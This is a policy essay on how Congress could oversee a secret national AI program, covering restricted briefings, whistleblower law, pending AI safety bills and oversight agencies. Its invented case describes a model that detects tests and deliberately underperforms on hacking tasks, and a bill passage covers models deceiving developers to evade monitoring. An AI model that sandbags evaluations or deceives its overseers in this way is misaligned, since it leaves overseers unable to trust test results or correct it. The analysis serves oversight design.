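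Leaders of the Appropriations committees can cut a program in the classified annex to a spending bill. Other members may know just as much about the program but be unable to stop its funding. In December 2004, Senator Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, and several colleagues publicly opposed a secret program they could not name. Press reports identified it as a stealth spy satellite that might cost $9.5 billion. The Senate Intelligence Committee had voted to end it, but the appropriators kept funding it until the director of national intelligence canceled it in 2007.

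A member could also reveal a secret in a speech on the floor. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say there, but their chamber can punish them, and they might never get another sensitive briefing. The 1976 resolution that created the Senate Intelligence Committee includes a procedure for the Senate to release classified information over the president's objection, though the Senate has apparently never used it to do so. Members can also hear directly from a program's employees under separate whistleblower rules.

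### The Manhattan Project in 1944

The Army paid for the first part of the Manhattan Project from general wartime funds, without telling Congress what it was building. By early 1944 the project needed about $600 million for the next fiscal year, and officials doubted that they could hide that much spending without help.

On February 18, 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff General George Marshall and Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, met with House leaders in Speaker Sam Rayburn's office. Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin joined Rayburn. The visitors explained that the Army was building an atomic bomb, that Germany might be doing the same, and that they needed money for the project without a public debate. The three leaders agreed to help.

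In June, Stimson and Bush made the same case to four senators: Majority Leader Alben Barkley, Minority Leader Wallace White, and two senior members who handled military spending, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. Congress then approved the money inside a much larger military bill, under headings that gave no hint of a bomb. Most members who voted for it did not know the project existed.

Other members had noticed the spending. In June 1943, Senator Harry Truman, who led a Senate committee investigating waste in the war effort, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. He dropped the matter at Stimson's request. When Truman tried again in March 1944, Stimson refused to let the committee's investigators in. Truman got a full explanation only in April 1945, after becoming president.

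Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, threatened in early 1945 to challenge the Manhattan Project's spending on the House floor. Officials persuaded him to wait. In May, he and four other members of the committee toured Oak Ridge, where the Army was enriching uranium, and left satisfied. By then the project had spent most of the roughly $2 billion it would cost by the end of the war.

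After the briefings, the project got its money and the congressional leaders kept the secret, as Stimson wanted. But the leaders could not check what he told them about the project's cost, progress or dangers. If they doubted the science, they could ask only the people who wanted the money. The leaders had agreed to help the project avoid scrutiny, so their knowledge did little to improve oversight by the rest of Congress.

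Today the Army would have to notify the Armed Services and Appropriations committees before starting a similar special access program, but it could seek a waiver and give the details only to their leaders. A president who saw advanced AI as another race for the bomb might well seek one, and Congress's example from 1944 would make it harder for the leaders to refuse. Their decision would differ, though, because in 1944 the United States was in a world war and congressional leaders had good reason to fear a German bomb.

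### Senator Rockefeller's letter in 2003

After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush let the NSA intercept some international communications of people in the United States without a warrant. The White House told only a few congressional leaders. On July 17, 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney and the heads of the CIA and the NSA briefed the leaders of the two intelligence committees, including Senator Jay Rockefeller, vice chair of the Senate committee.

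That day Rockefeller wrote to Cheney by hand. "I am neither a technician nor an attorney," he explained. Because the secrecy rules kept him from consulting staff or a lawyer, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities." He also asked for more information and for access to independent legal or technical expertise. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices as a record.

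The program continued. Rockefeller made the letter public in December 2005, after *The New York Times* revealed the surveillance, and said the White House had never addressed the concerns in it. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chair, answered that senators had many ways to influence the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools." He also said Rockefeller had not objected during the briefings.

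Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have pressed Cheney harder or tried to block other business. But a funding limit would have needed votes from senators who did not know about the program. Rockefeller would also have had to write it without a lawyer's help, though the subject was largely surveillance law.

The White House's legal basis for the small briefings was weak too. In January 2006 the Congressional Research Service concluded that the program looked like intelligence collection, not covert action. If so, limiting notice to the Gang of Eight appeared inconsistent with the National Security Act, which required notice to the full committees. The administration argued that the act's language about protecting sensitive sources and methods let it limit who was briefed. A future administration could make the same argument about a secret AI program in an intelligence agency.

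In late 2003 Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, found serious flaws in the legal opinions supporting the program, a problem Rockefeller had been unable to investigate. The White House had withheld these opinions even from the NSA's lawyers. In March 2004 senior Justice Department officials refused to approve part of the program and prepared to resign, and Bush then changed it. If the White House had shared the opinions, a cleared lawyer working for the committee might have raised some of the same objections earlier.

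### The double black box

Rockefeller at least knew roughly what the program did, and a good lawyer with the documents could have judged whether it was legal. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House national security lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI would make this kind of oversight harder. Deeks describes national security agencies as one black box, because secrecy hides their decisions from the public, and advanced AI systems as another, because even their developers often can't explain why they produced a particular answer.

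Voters can't watch secret agencies directly, so they rely on overseers such as congressional committees, inspectors general, courts and the government's own lawyers. Deeks argues that these overseers are supposed to check that officials act lawfully and competently and can give reasons for their decisions. When an official relies on an AI system, overseers who get access to the secret may still be unable to tell whether the decision was sound, and the official may not know either.

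When an AI program is both secret and hard to understand, each problem gets in the way of the usual solution to the other. Thousands of outside researchers can test a public AI system and compare results, even if it is hard to understand. A few trusted people can inspect a secret program for everyone else if it is easy to understand. A secret AI program would exclude most of the researchers and leave the inspection to a few members of Congress, who would probably need those researchers' help.

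Suppose officials told the Gang of Eight that a new model had passed 98% of its safety tests. The members would need to know whether the failures were trivial, whether the model could detect that it was being tested, and whether the testers worked for the person in charge of meeting the deadline. Officials could easily answer the last question but might honestly disagree about the first two, and the members would probably hear only the agency's official view.

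The problem may be less severe than this. Testers can learn a great deal about an AI system from its behavior without understanding how it works inside, much as regulators approve some drugs before anyone knows exactly how they work. Agencies also want systems they can rely on, and the government can hire researchers with clearances. Deeks writes mainly about agencies that use AI to help choose targets, find suspects or defend networks, but the argument applies at least as well to a program to build general AI, whose overseers would have to judge a system before anyone had much experience using it.

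In a 2023 essay for *Lawfare*, Deeks suggested regulating high-risk national security AI somewhat like covert action. Congress would define which uses were most dangerous, and the president or a senior official would have to approve them and notify the appropriate committees. This would close part of the gap in current law, because the duty to report would depend on how dangerous the AI was rather than which agency ran it. It would not give the members who were notified any more technical help.

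### Disputes over briefings in 2025 and 2026

Notice laws don't require most congressional briefings, so the administration and the committee chairs have wide discretion over whom to include. After American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the White House delayed a briefing for senators and said it would share less classified information with Congress, because someone had leaked an early assessment of the damage. Nobody had publicly established that the leak came from Congress. In October 2025, officials briefed Republican senators, but no Democrats, on the legal case for military strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, protested.

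Republicans have complained too. Roll Call's *Senators want a briefing as Trump touts Iran ‘deal’* (2026) reported that even some of Trump's Senate allies wanted more information about the June 2026 agreement with Iran.

Classified briefings on AI can reach a large audience. Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says* describes one in July 2023 that about 70 senators attended, with the deputy defense secretary and the director of national intelligence among the speakers. In September 2026 Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, asked for another briefing for all senators. According to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), he wanted officials to explain their framework for testing frontier models before release, which he said they had not made public. His statement gave no date. As a party leader, Schumer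 is in the Gang of Eight and would receive notice of even the most restricted programs, but the notice laws do not clearly cover the government's testing of private companies' models.

On June 12, 2026, according to the letter from Schiff's office, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing a security concern that it did not disclose. Senator Warner's office (2026) announced in August that he and four other Democrats had asked the administration how it judges a model's risk to national security. Warner sees more classified information than almost anyone else in Congress, but he asked for these standards in a public letter. A Commerce Department order to a private company is neither an intelligence activity nor a special access program, so none of the notice laws clearly required anyone to explain it to him.

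AI companies have sometimes been more forthcoming. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that the two companies gave separate classified briefings to a House committee's staff in April. Anthropic also gave the House Homeland Security Committee a closed-door briefing on its Mythos model, with a live demonstration. CyberScoop reports that the committee's Democrats asked for a classified briefing as well. Companies have reason to cooperate because Congress may regulate them and they want to sell to the government. A classified federal program would have less need to win members over, and its staff could not offer a briefing without their agency's permission.

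Committees also exclude one another. House Republicans dropped the Intelligence Committee from the December 1 interview with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, leaving only Foreign Affairs and the China select committee. Solender and Curi (2026) report in *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang* that Democrats had no part in the decision. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on House Intelligence, blamed the committee's own chair, Rick Crawford. Himes argued that regular intelligence briefings made the committee "uniquely positioned" to ask how Nvidia's best chips had ended up in China.

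The members who knew the most relevant secrets were therefore not in the room with the witness. The same could easily happen with a national AI program if House Intelligence received the classified test results while House Science questioned the contractor that built the model. House committees will have the same rivalries when Democrats take over the House.

### The case for telling only a few people

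The main argument for small briefings is that every additional person who knows a secret adds some risk of a leak. AI secrets may also be unusually easy to use. A foreign laboratory that learned which new training method worked could save months of research, even without the code. Congress has accepted the argument about leaks before. A 1974 law required presidents to report covert actions to as many as eight committees, and the 1980 law reduced that to the two intelligence committees.

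But Congress would be a small part of the risk. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and the Soviet Union learned the project's most important secrets from scientists who worked on it, such as Klaus Fuchs. Soviet intelligence knew about the bomb while Truman, a senator investigating war spending, did not. A national AI program would also have thousands of employees and contractors, so briefing 20 members and a few cleared staff would only slightly increase the number of people with access. Members could also judge most safety problems without seeing the model's weights or the details of a new training method.

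Small briefings can also be faster. Officials can reach eight people in an afternoon, while a full committee may take days to assemble. Speed would matter if a model had escaped or a foreign government had stolen it. It is a weaker reason to keep briefings small for a planned training run, because officials have months to inform a committee while they prepare. For emergencies, Congress could let officials tell a few leaders immediately and the full committees within days.

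Supporters of small briefings also expect officials to be more honest when they worry less about hostile questions or leaks. Officials might admit to eight people, but not to 50, that they don't understand a model's behavior. This is plausible, but privacy doesn't guarantee candor. At a September 2026 briefing on defense strategy, a Pentagon leader frustrated senators from both parties by being opaque (Mascaro and Finley, 2026, *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing on US defense*). Roll Call covered the briefing under the headline *Pentagon official’s ‘contemptuous’ briefing sparks bipartisan ire* (2026). The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which worked largely in secret, was better able to get answers because it had its own expert staff and controlled the laws that the agency it oversaw needed.

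Congress could keep the number of briefed members small and still give them more help. Rockefeller asked Cheney for enough expertise to understand the surveillance program, not for all 100 senators to be told about it. Since the late 1990s, the Senate Intelligence Committee has used a Technical Advisory Group of outside scientists with clearances, and Congress could give a similar group access to a secret AI program's test records. The group would need the right to see failed tests and to speak with the testers without their managers present. Otherwise it would depend on the same official account as the members it advised.

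## How would a safety warning reach a committee able to act?

A safety warning can lead to action only if someone detects a failure, the law lets that person report it outside the program, the report reaches a committee that understands it, and that committee can change the program's funding or the law governing it. Scientists with clearances can explain a failed safety test to Congress only after someone has run the test and passed on the result.

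A warning has an effect only if an evaluator finds the problem, the law allows the report, and a committee both understands it and acts on it. The system can therefore be unreliable even if each of these four steps is fairly reliable. If each step worked 80% of the time, a figure invented for illustration, and independently of the others, about 41% of warnings would get through. Sending the report to a second committee with the same chance of understanding it and acting on it would raise the figure to 56%. Adding more committees could not raise it above 64%, because they would all depend on the same evaluator and the same law. The calculation assumes that each committee works just as hard when others share the job.

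### Where a warning can get lost

Detection depends on who runs the tests and what they may examine. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups complained that neither members of Congress nor the public can really tell what the most advanced models can do. A federal program could have the same problem internally. If one committee wrote the rules for the safety unit and another wrote the rules for the training team, the testers might be legally required to examine models they had no legal right to see.

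A safety warning can fail to reach a committee because the information is secret or because the person who has it is afraid to report it. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and that one of them believed the reason was "prioritizing safety" over the company's near-term interests. One employee's account does not prove the reason for the firings, but other employees who hear it may hesitate to report safety concerns.

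A safety warning can reach members who don't understand it. The intelligence committees have secure rooms and cleared staff, but few people who could judge an AI evaluation. The House Science Committee knows more about testing but might have no right to see the results.

A safety report is hardest to act on when the committee that understands it controls neither the program's law nor its budget. House Science could understand a report on a Pentagon model immediately, but it would then have to persuade Armed Services or the Defense subcommittee, whose members might trust the Pentagon's explanation more.

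### An invented case

Suppose an evaluator in a national AI program tests whether a new model can break into computer networks. The model fails most of the tasks, but completes the same tasks when the evaluator disguises them as routine maintenance. It appears to detect tests and deliberately underperform on them. The program's manager thinks the result is a quirk of the test and plans to start training a larger model in six weeks. The evaluator wants Congress to know before training starts.

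The table shows where the report could go. It assumes that each agency trains the model as well as testing it.

| Where the program sits | Inspector general | Main whistleblower law | Committees likely to receive the report | Who could stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence Community | Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act | House and Senate Intelligence | Defense subcommittees |
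| Oak Ridge, a civilian Energy Department laboratory | Energy Department | Federal contractor whistleblower law | House Science, Senate Energy and Natural Resources | Energy and Water Development subcommittees |
| Commerce Department (NIST) | Commerce Department | Whistleblower Protection Act | House Science, Senate Commerce | Commerce, Justice, Science subcommittees |

### Through an intelligence agency

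The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets intelligence employees and contractors report an "urgent concern" to Congress. An evaluator would take the complaint to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The inspector general then sends it to the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the two intelligence committees. An evaluator at the NSA would follow a similar process through that agency's inspector general or the Pentagon's.

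If everyone met the deadlines, the committees would have the complaint after three weeks, halfway to the training run. But in this case, the director who would forward the complaint also runs the program it is about.

A director held up a complaint in 2019. On August 12, an intelligence employee filed one about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found it credible within two weeks, but the acting director, Joseph Maguire, did not forward it on time because Justice Department lawyers had concluded that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. The committees received it on September 25, 44 days after the employee filed it. A safety warning delayed that long would reach them two days after the larger model began training.

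Congress has since given the inspector general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, which should prevent the same dispute. Courts still cannot review a director's failure to forward a complaint.

The definition of an urgent concern might also be an obstacle, because it covers serious problems in an intelligence activity but excludes differences of opinion about public policy. The manager could argue that the evaluator simply wanted the government to accept less risk. The evaluator would have a better case with a specific complaint, such as that the program had told Congress the model was incapable of a task it could do.

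If the inspector general rejected the complaint, the evaluator could still contact the intelligence committees, after giving notice and getting instructions on how to do so securely. The act does not provide the same access to House Science, which might understand the test better, or to the Defense appropriations subcommittees, which could cut off funding. Members of House Intelligence who also sit on Appropriations might pass on the concern, though secrecy rules would limit what they could tell their colleagues.

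The 1998 act does not itself protect anyone from retaliation. Later laws forbid agencies from punishing employees and contractors for using these channels, but leave enforcement to the agencies and inspectors general. An evaluator who lost a job or a clearance generally could not take the case to court.

### Through an Energy Department laboratory

At Oak Ridge, the evaluator would probably work for UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs the laboratory, rather than for the federal government. The federal contractor whistleblower law (41 U.S.C. § 4712) protects contractors' employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to any member of Congress, a committee's staff, the GAO or an inspector general. If the test results were unclassified, the evaluator could call the House Science Committee the same day, without telling the Energy Secretary.

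The law covers gross mismanagement of a federal contract and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", among other things. It might not cover a model that hides its abilities inside a locked laboratory. In 2010 a federal appeals court considered the same words about danger, which also appear in the law for federal employees, in the case of Teresa Chambers, a former head of the U.S. Park Police. The court looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The evaluator could probably show that a network attack would be serious, but would have more trouble showing that one was likely or would happen soon.

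Workers at nuclear sites have an additional whistleblower law, but it covers nuclear safety. Congress has passed nothing similar for AI safety.

Section 4712 excludes work that contractors do for intelligence agencies. If Oak Ridge built the model for the NSA, the evaluator would lose this protection and have to use the intelligence route, even if the job were otherwise the same. If one model served both scientists and intelligence agencies, the evaluator would need a lawyer to find out which committee could lawfully hear about it.

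Once the report arrived, House Science could question the laboratory's managers and the Energy Secretary. The Energy and Water subcommittees could bar further spending on the training run, but they might not have heard from the evaluator. House Science and the subcommittees can all meet with cleared staff, so they could share information if their chairs wanted to. If the laboratory were a nuclear weapons laboratory, the Armed Services committees could also act on the report.

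### Through the Commerce Department

NIST employs many of its own scientists, and the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 would cover an evaluator on its staff. That evaluator could go directly to Congress, to the Commerce Department's inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal employees. The act also protects some classified reports to Congress, as long as an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and the report doesn't reveal intelligence sources or methods.

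If NIST ran the program, the report would go to House Science and Senate Commerce, which have both worked on bills about testing AI. The evaluator would therefore have the shortest route to members likely to understand the problem. But NIST is the least likely of the three to run a large, secret training program.

NIST might instead test a model that the Pentagon had trained. The Commerce, Justice, Science subcommittees would then control funding for the evaluators but not for the training run. The most they could do with that funding power would be to cut the tests, which would make matters worse.

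The protections against retaliation are also slow. Federal employees usually appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which had too few members to decide appeals between January 2017 and March 2022. Contractors' employees can go to court only after complaining to the inspector general, who has 180 days to investigate. The next model would probably be finished before anyone ruled on whether the evaluator should get the job back.

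Inspectors general can lose their jobs too. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 of them in one night, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the removals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials who sued. A whistleblower who knew this might prefer to go straight to Congress when the law allows it.

No committee could get a law passed within the evaluator's six weeks unless both chambers treated the matter as an emergency. In practice, a chair would call the head of the agency, ask for a delay and threaten next year's budget. The agency would take that threat more seriously from an appropriator than from the chair of House Science. Congress could make the outcome depend less on such calls by requiring in advance, by law, that the next training run wait until independent experts have reviewed any evidence of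 a model deceiving its testers.

### Company employees and outside evaluators

A national AI program would probably rely on private companies for at least some of its models and tests, and those companies' employees have patchy protection. Section 4712 may help people at companies with federal contracts, and a similar law covers the Pentagon's contractors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its staff now have that protection. But an Anthropic evaluator who reported that a model had misled its testers would still have to show that the company had misled investors.

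The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced with bipartisan support, would fill much of this gap. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, describe it as the first federal bill written specifically for people in AI companies who raise safety concerns. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believed they were reporting a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator, or any committee or member of Congress. A company that retaliated would have to reinstate the worker and pay double the lost wages, and it could not use a nondisclosure agreement to block a protected report.

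The bill had not become law by July 2026, when Gitau and colleagues published their analysis. Like Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Because workers would file retaliation complaints with the Labor Department, the committees that handle labor have a strong claim to the bill, although other committees know more about AI.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to its requirement that a report of danger concern a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to that danger. In the invented case, the manager looked at the result, decided it was a quirk and carried on. A company could call that review an appropriate response. The evaluator would then have to prove that the danger was real and also that the review was inadequate, a second requirement that federal employees don't face.

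The bill also leaves out many outside evaluators. A researcher at an independent testing organization may see that a developer has reported only its best results, but the bill doesn't cover researchers who neither work for the developer nor have a contract with it. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone who has access to a nonpublic AI system under a written agreement.

This gap will soon matter more, because many of the people best placed to detect a failure may soon work for auditing firms that depend on AI companies for business. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

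### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Three bills from 2026 would set up official channels for at least some safety information, so that exposing a failure would not always require a whistleblower. Hashim and colleagues explain that each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December.

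Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and released a revised version in November. The revision would add self-improving AI to the bill's list of catastrophic risks and let states adopt stronger rules. Obernolte has not formally backed the revision.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An earlier draft allowed 15 days. The July version defines four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring.

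The deception clause excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior", and it covers other deception only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exclusion is sensible up to a point, since researchers deliberately provoke models into deceiving them and would otherwise have to report every successful experiment. But in the invented case, the evaluator first ran an ordinary test of hacking ability, then disguised the tasks to find out whether the model had been hiding something. A developer could argue that the second test was designed to elicit deception and that the result therefore did not have to be reported.

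The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organizations for testing. These are private auditors licensed by the government. In the July text, they assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An auditor can lose its license if models it approved turn out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This exception gives auditors a good reason to put the problems they find in writing.

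An individual employee has less reason to report an incident. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), a broader bill released in June by the same sponsors, had a section on protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, but the July FRONTIER Act left it out. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. The LessWrong post describes the problem more precisely, saying that any member of the public could report an incident confidentially, but an employee who did so could still be fired.

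Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Schiff had praised placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, and the bill, like FRONTIER, has independent verification organizations do the testing. A license requirement gives the government a clear point at which it can block a release. But release may be too late for the evaluator, who is worried about the next training run, and a government program that kept its models for its own use might never release one.

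The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release, and the Commerce Secretary could block models that failed to meet federal standards. The draft would also require incident reporting and include civil penalties, according to the sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy, of Utah, is the only Republican formally backing any of the three bills.

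As federal employees, government evaluators would presumably be protected by the Whistleblower Protection Act and could go straight to Congress, an advantage the sponsors do not mention. Private auditors under FRONTIER or MONITOR would have no such general right. The SAFE AI Act therefore does the most for both detection and reporting. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start.

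### Who in Congress would see the reports

Under the July FRONTIER Act, companies' reports would go first to the executive branch, to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates this office. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation, so senators could not use a confirmation hearing to get a promise to share serious incidents.

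The committees that oversee the Commerce Department would be most likely to ask for the reports. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the House referred the July bill to Energy and Commerce, and additionally to Science. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee would probably take the lead. Armed Services and Intelligence would have no routine right to the reports, even if the Pentagon or the NSA used the same model. None of the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors sits on Energy and Commerce, which helps explain why Beyer said they were working "in coordination with committees of jurisdiction."

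Trahan sees the choice of the Commerce Department as a benefit. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), she told an audience in September that the bill would put AI safety "out in the open" there and keep it from disappearing into the secretive parts of government. More members could discuss reports from Commerce than reports from a spy agency. But the public regulator would still be outside the national security agencies, where a secret program would be.

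Hawley and Blumenthal's bill for an Energy Department testing program gives Congress a clearer role. According to the U.S. Senate text, its purposes include providing Congress with "the empirical data, lessons, and insights necessary for Federal oversight". The department would update Congress every year, which would be too late for a training run that starts in six weeks. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the bill has no standing system for reporting incidents.

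### Whether the bills would bind a government program

The July FRONTIER Act would probably not cover a model that the government built for itself. It applies to developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce," and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government." Its main duties also apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The hypothetical $20 billion program would meet the spending test, but it might sell nothing and so have no revenue. A company that trained models for both the government and other customers would be easier to cover, although it might still claim the exclusion for work that agencies had lawfully ordered.

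The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts also target companies. Courts generally do not read a law as regulating the federal government unless Congress makes that clear. A Commerce Department regulator would also have little practical power over the Pentagon or the White House, and the president could settle any dispute between the regulator and the program in the program's favor.

If one of these bills became law, OpenAI might have to report a loss of control to the government within days, while a federal laboratory that had the same accident would have to report only what its own agency's rules required. Congress could fix this with a short section applying the same testing and reporting duties to federal programs, with classified reports where necessary. It would also have to name the committees that receive the reports, because otherwise each agency could choose the committee it preferred.

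### Who would explain the report to Congress?

If the evaluator's report reached the committee, someone would have to decide whether the model had hidden its abilities or the disguised tasks had just been easier to understand. An expert would check how many times the evaluator ran each version, ask for the tasks to be disguised in new ways, and compare the model with an earlier one. Few committee staff could do this themselves, and the rest would have to ask the manager whom the report criticized.

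The GAO has the largest technical staff serving Congress. In 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which grew to more than 100 people. In 2021 the GAO published a framework for auditing federal AI systems, covering governance, data, performance and monitoring. An auditor could use it to ask who had authority to stop the training run and whether the program had kept records of failed tests. The team also briefs committees and writes short explanations of new technologies.

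Like the rest of the GAO, the team reviews slowly and has limited access to intelligence agencies. It also depends on the appropriators for funding. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting the GAO's budget by about half, though the final law kept it roughly level. To act within the evaluator's six weeks, Congress would need GAO experts who already had clearances and knew the program's tests.

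Congress once had a separate agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, sat on its board. Because the office served committees in both chambers, Armed Services and Science could work from the same technical study even when they disagreed about policy.

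The office sometimes contradicted the government's experts. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, on President Reagan's plan for missile defenses in space. Carter had access to classified research and concluded that a near-perfect defense was so unlikely that the country should not base its policy on one. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper. The office had outside experts review it instead, and kept it in print. A 1988 report by the office warned that the system's software might fail catastrophically the first time it faced a real attack, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions. Evaluators of advanced AI have a similar problem if a model can tell a test from real use.

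Republicans closed the office in 1995, after winning control of Congress and promising to cut its spending. They argued that its work duplicated what other agencies and universities did and that its studies often arrived too late to affect legislation. Slow delivery would be an even more serious problem for AI. A new office would need permanent staff who could answer a committee within days, in addition to any who write long reports.

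Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The office cost a little over $20 million a year, or between $40 million and $50 million at today's prices. That is about 0.2% of the hypothetical program's first-year budget.

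## Does divided oversight weaken control of an agency?

A second committee makes a safety warning more likely to get through, unless sharing the job makes both committees much less careful. Critics of divided oversight think it does, because each overseer will leave the tedious work to the others. They also argue that an agency with several overseers can choose which one to obey.

Suppose the Energy Department runs a national AI program. The House Science Committee asks it to finish safety tests before the next training run, while Energy and Commerce presses the Energy Secretary to stay on schedule. Neither request is a law, so the secretary can follow the more convenient one and truthfully tell the other committee that Congress asked for it. Gibson (2017), in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, argues that having many overseers encourages intelligence agencies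 to engage in this kind of "forum shopping." Gibson also expects the overseers to neglect their duties, so that adding a new oversight body after each scandal, as Washington tends to do, makes matters worse.

Committees that share oversight can neglect it even when they agree. Checking a laboratory's test records takes weeks of staff time, and if House Science does it, Energy and Commerce can read the results without doing that work. Each committee therefore has a reason to wait for the other, and if both wait, nobody checks the records.

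### A model of two committees and one agency

Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (2009) models this worry mathematically. An agency carries out a project that two committees both want. The agency knows how much of the cost is unavoidable, but the committees see only the total. Each committee can pay for an audit, which may reveal the unavoidable cost, and both committees learn what either audit finds. Each then separately rewards or punishes the agency, for example with praise or an embarrassing hearing, and the agency decides how hard to work at saving money.

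In an example with invented numbers, an audit costs 8 and always reveals the truth, which is worth 6 to each of two committees. The audit is worth 12 to them together, more than it costs, but a committee that paid for it alone would lose 2, so neither orders it. A single committee with the interests of both would order the audit.

The problem arises only when the audit costs between 6 and 12. At a cost of 5, either committee would order it alone, and at 13 it would not be worth doing at all. Publicity can also solve the problem. If the committee that ordered the audit got public credit worth another 3, its gain would be 9 and it would go ahead. But reading classified test records would probably not bring that kind of credit.

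More reliable audits can leave the committees worse off. Suppose learning the truth is worth 100 to each committee, and an audit costs 20 and has a 70% chance of finding it. A second audit raises the chance of success from 70% to 91%, which is worth 21 to the committee paying for it, so both committees conduct audits. Now suppose a better method raises each audit's chance of success to 75%. A second audit would then be worth only about 19, less than it costs, so only one committee conducts an audit. The chance of learning the truth falls from 91% to 75%, and the committees' combined gain, after costs, falls from 142 to 130.

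Gailmard also finds that special oversight committees may not help. As committees care more about oversight and less about benefits they can keep to themselves, such as publicity, they conduct too few audits over a wider range of costs.

In the model, the committees want the same things from the agency, so the loss of control comes entirely from having two of them. Two uninformed committees also get less effort from the agency than one uninformed committee, but once they are informed, two can do as well as one. This suggests that Congress could keep several committees and fund one shared source of information, such as a revived Office of Technology Assessment.

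### What federal executives reported in 2007 and 2008

In *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (2014), Clinton, Lewis and Selin looked for evidence across the federal government that divided oversight weakens control of agencies. They surveyed 6,690 federal executives and program managers in 2007 and 2008, when Democrats controlled Congress and George W. Bush, a Republican, was president. About a third, 2,225 people in 128 agencies and bureaus, answered at least part of the survey.

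The researchers asked executives how much influence congressional committees and the White House each had over their agency's policy decisions. They subtracted the rating for Congress from the rating for the White House, giving a score from −4 (total domination by Congress) to +4 (total domination by the White House). They also asked how many committees actively oversaw the agency, with choices of 0, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9 or more. The most common answer was 3–4. Asking executives made sense because Congress has no clear list of who oversees what. In 1993, one of its committees had to survey agency staff to find out.

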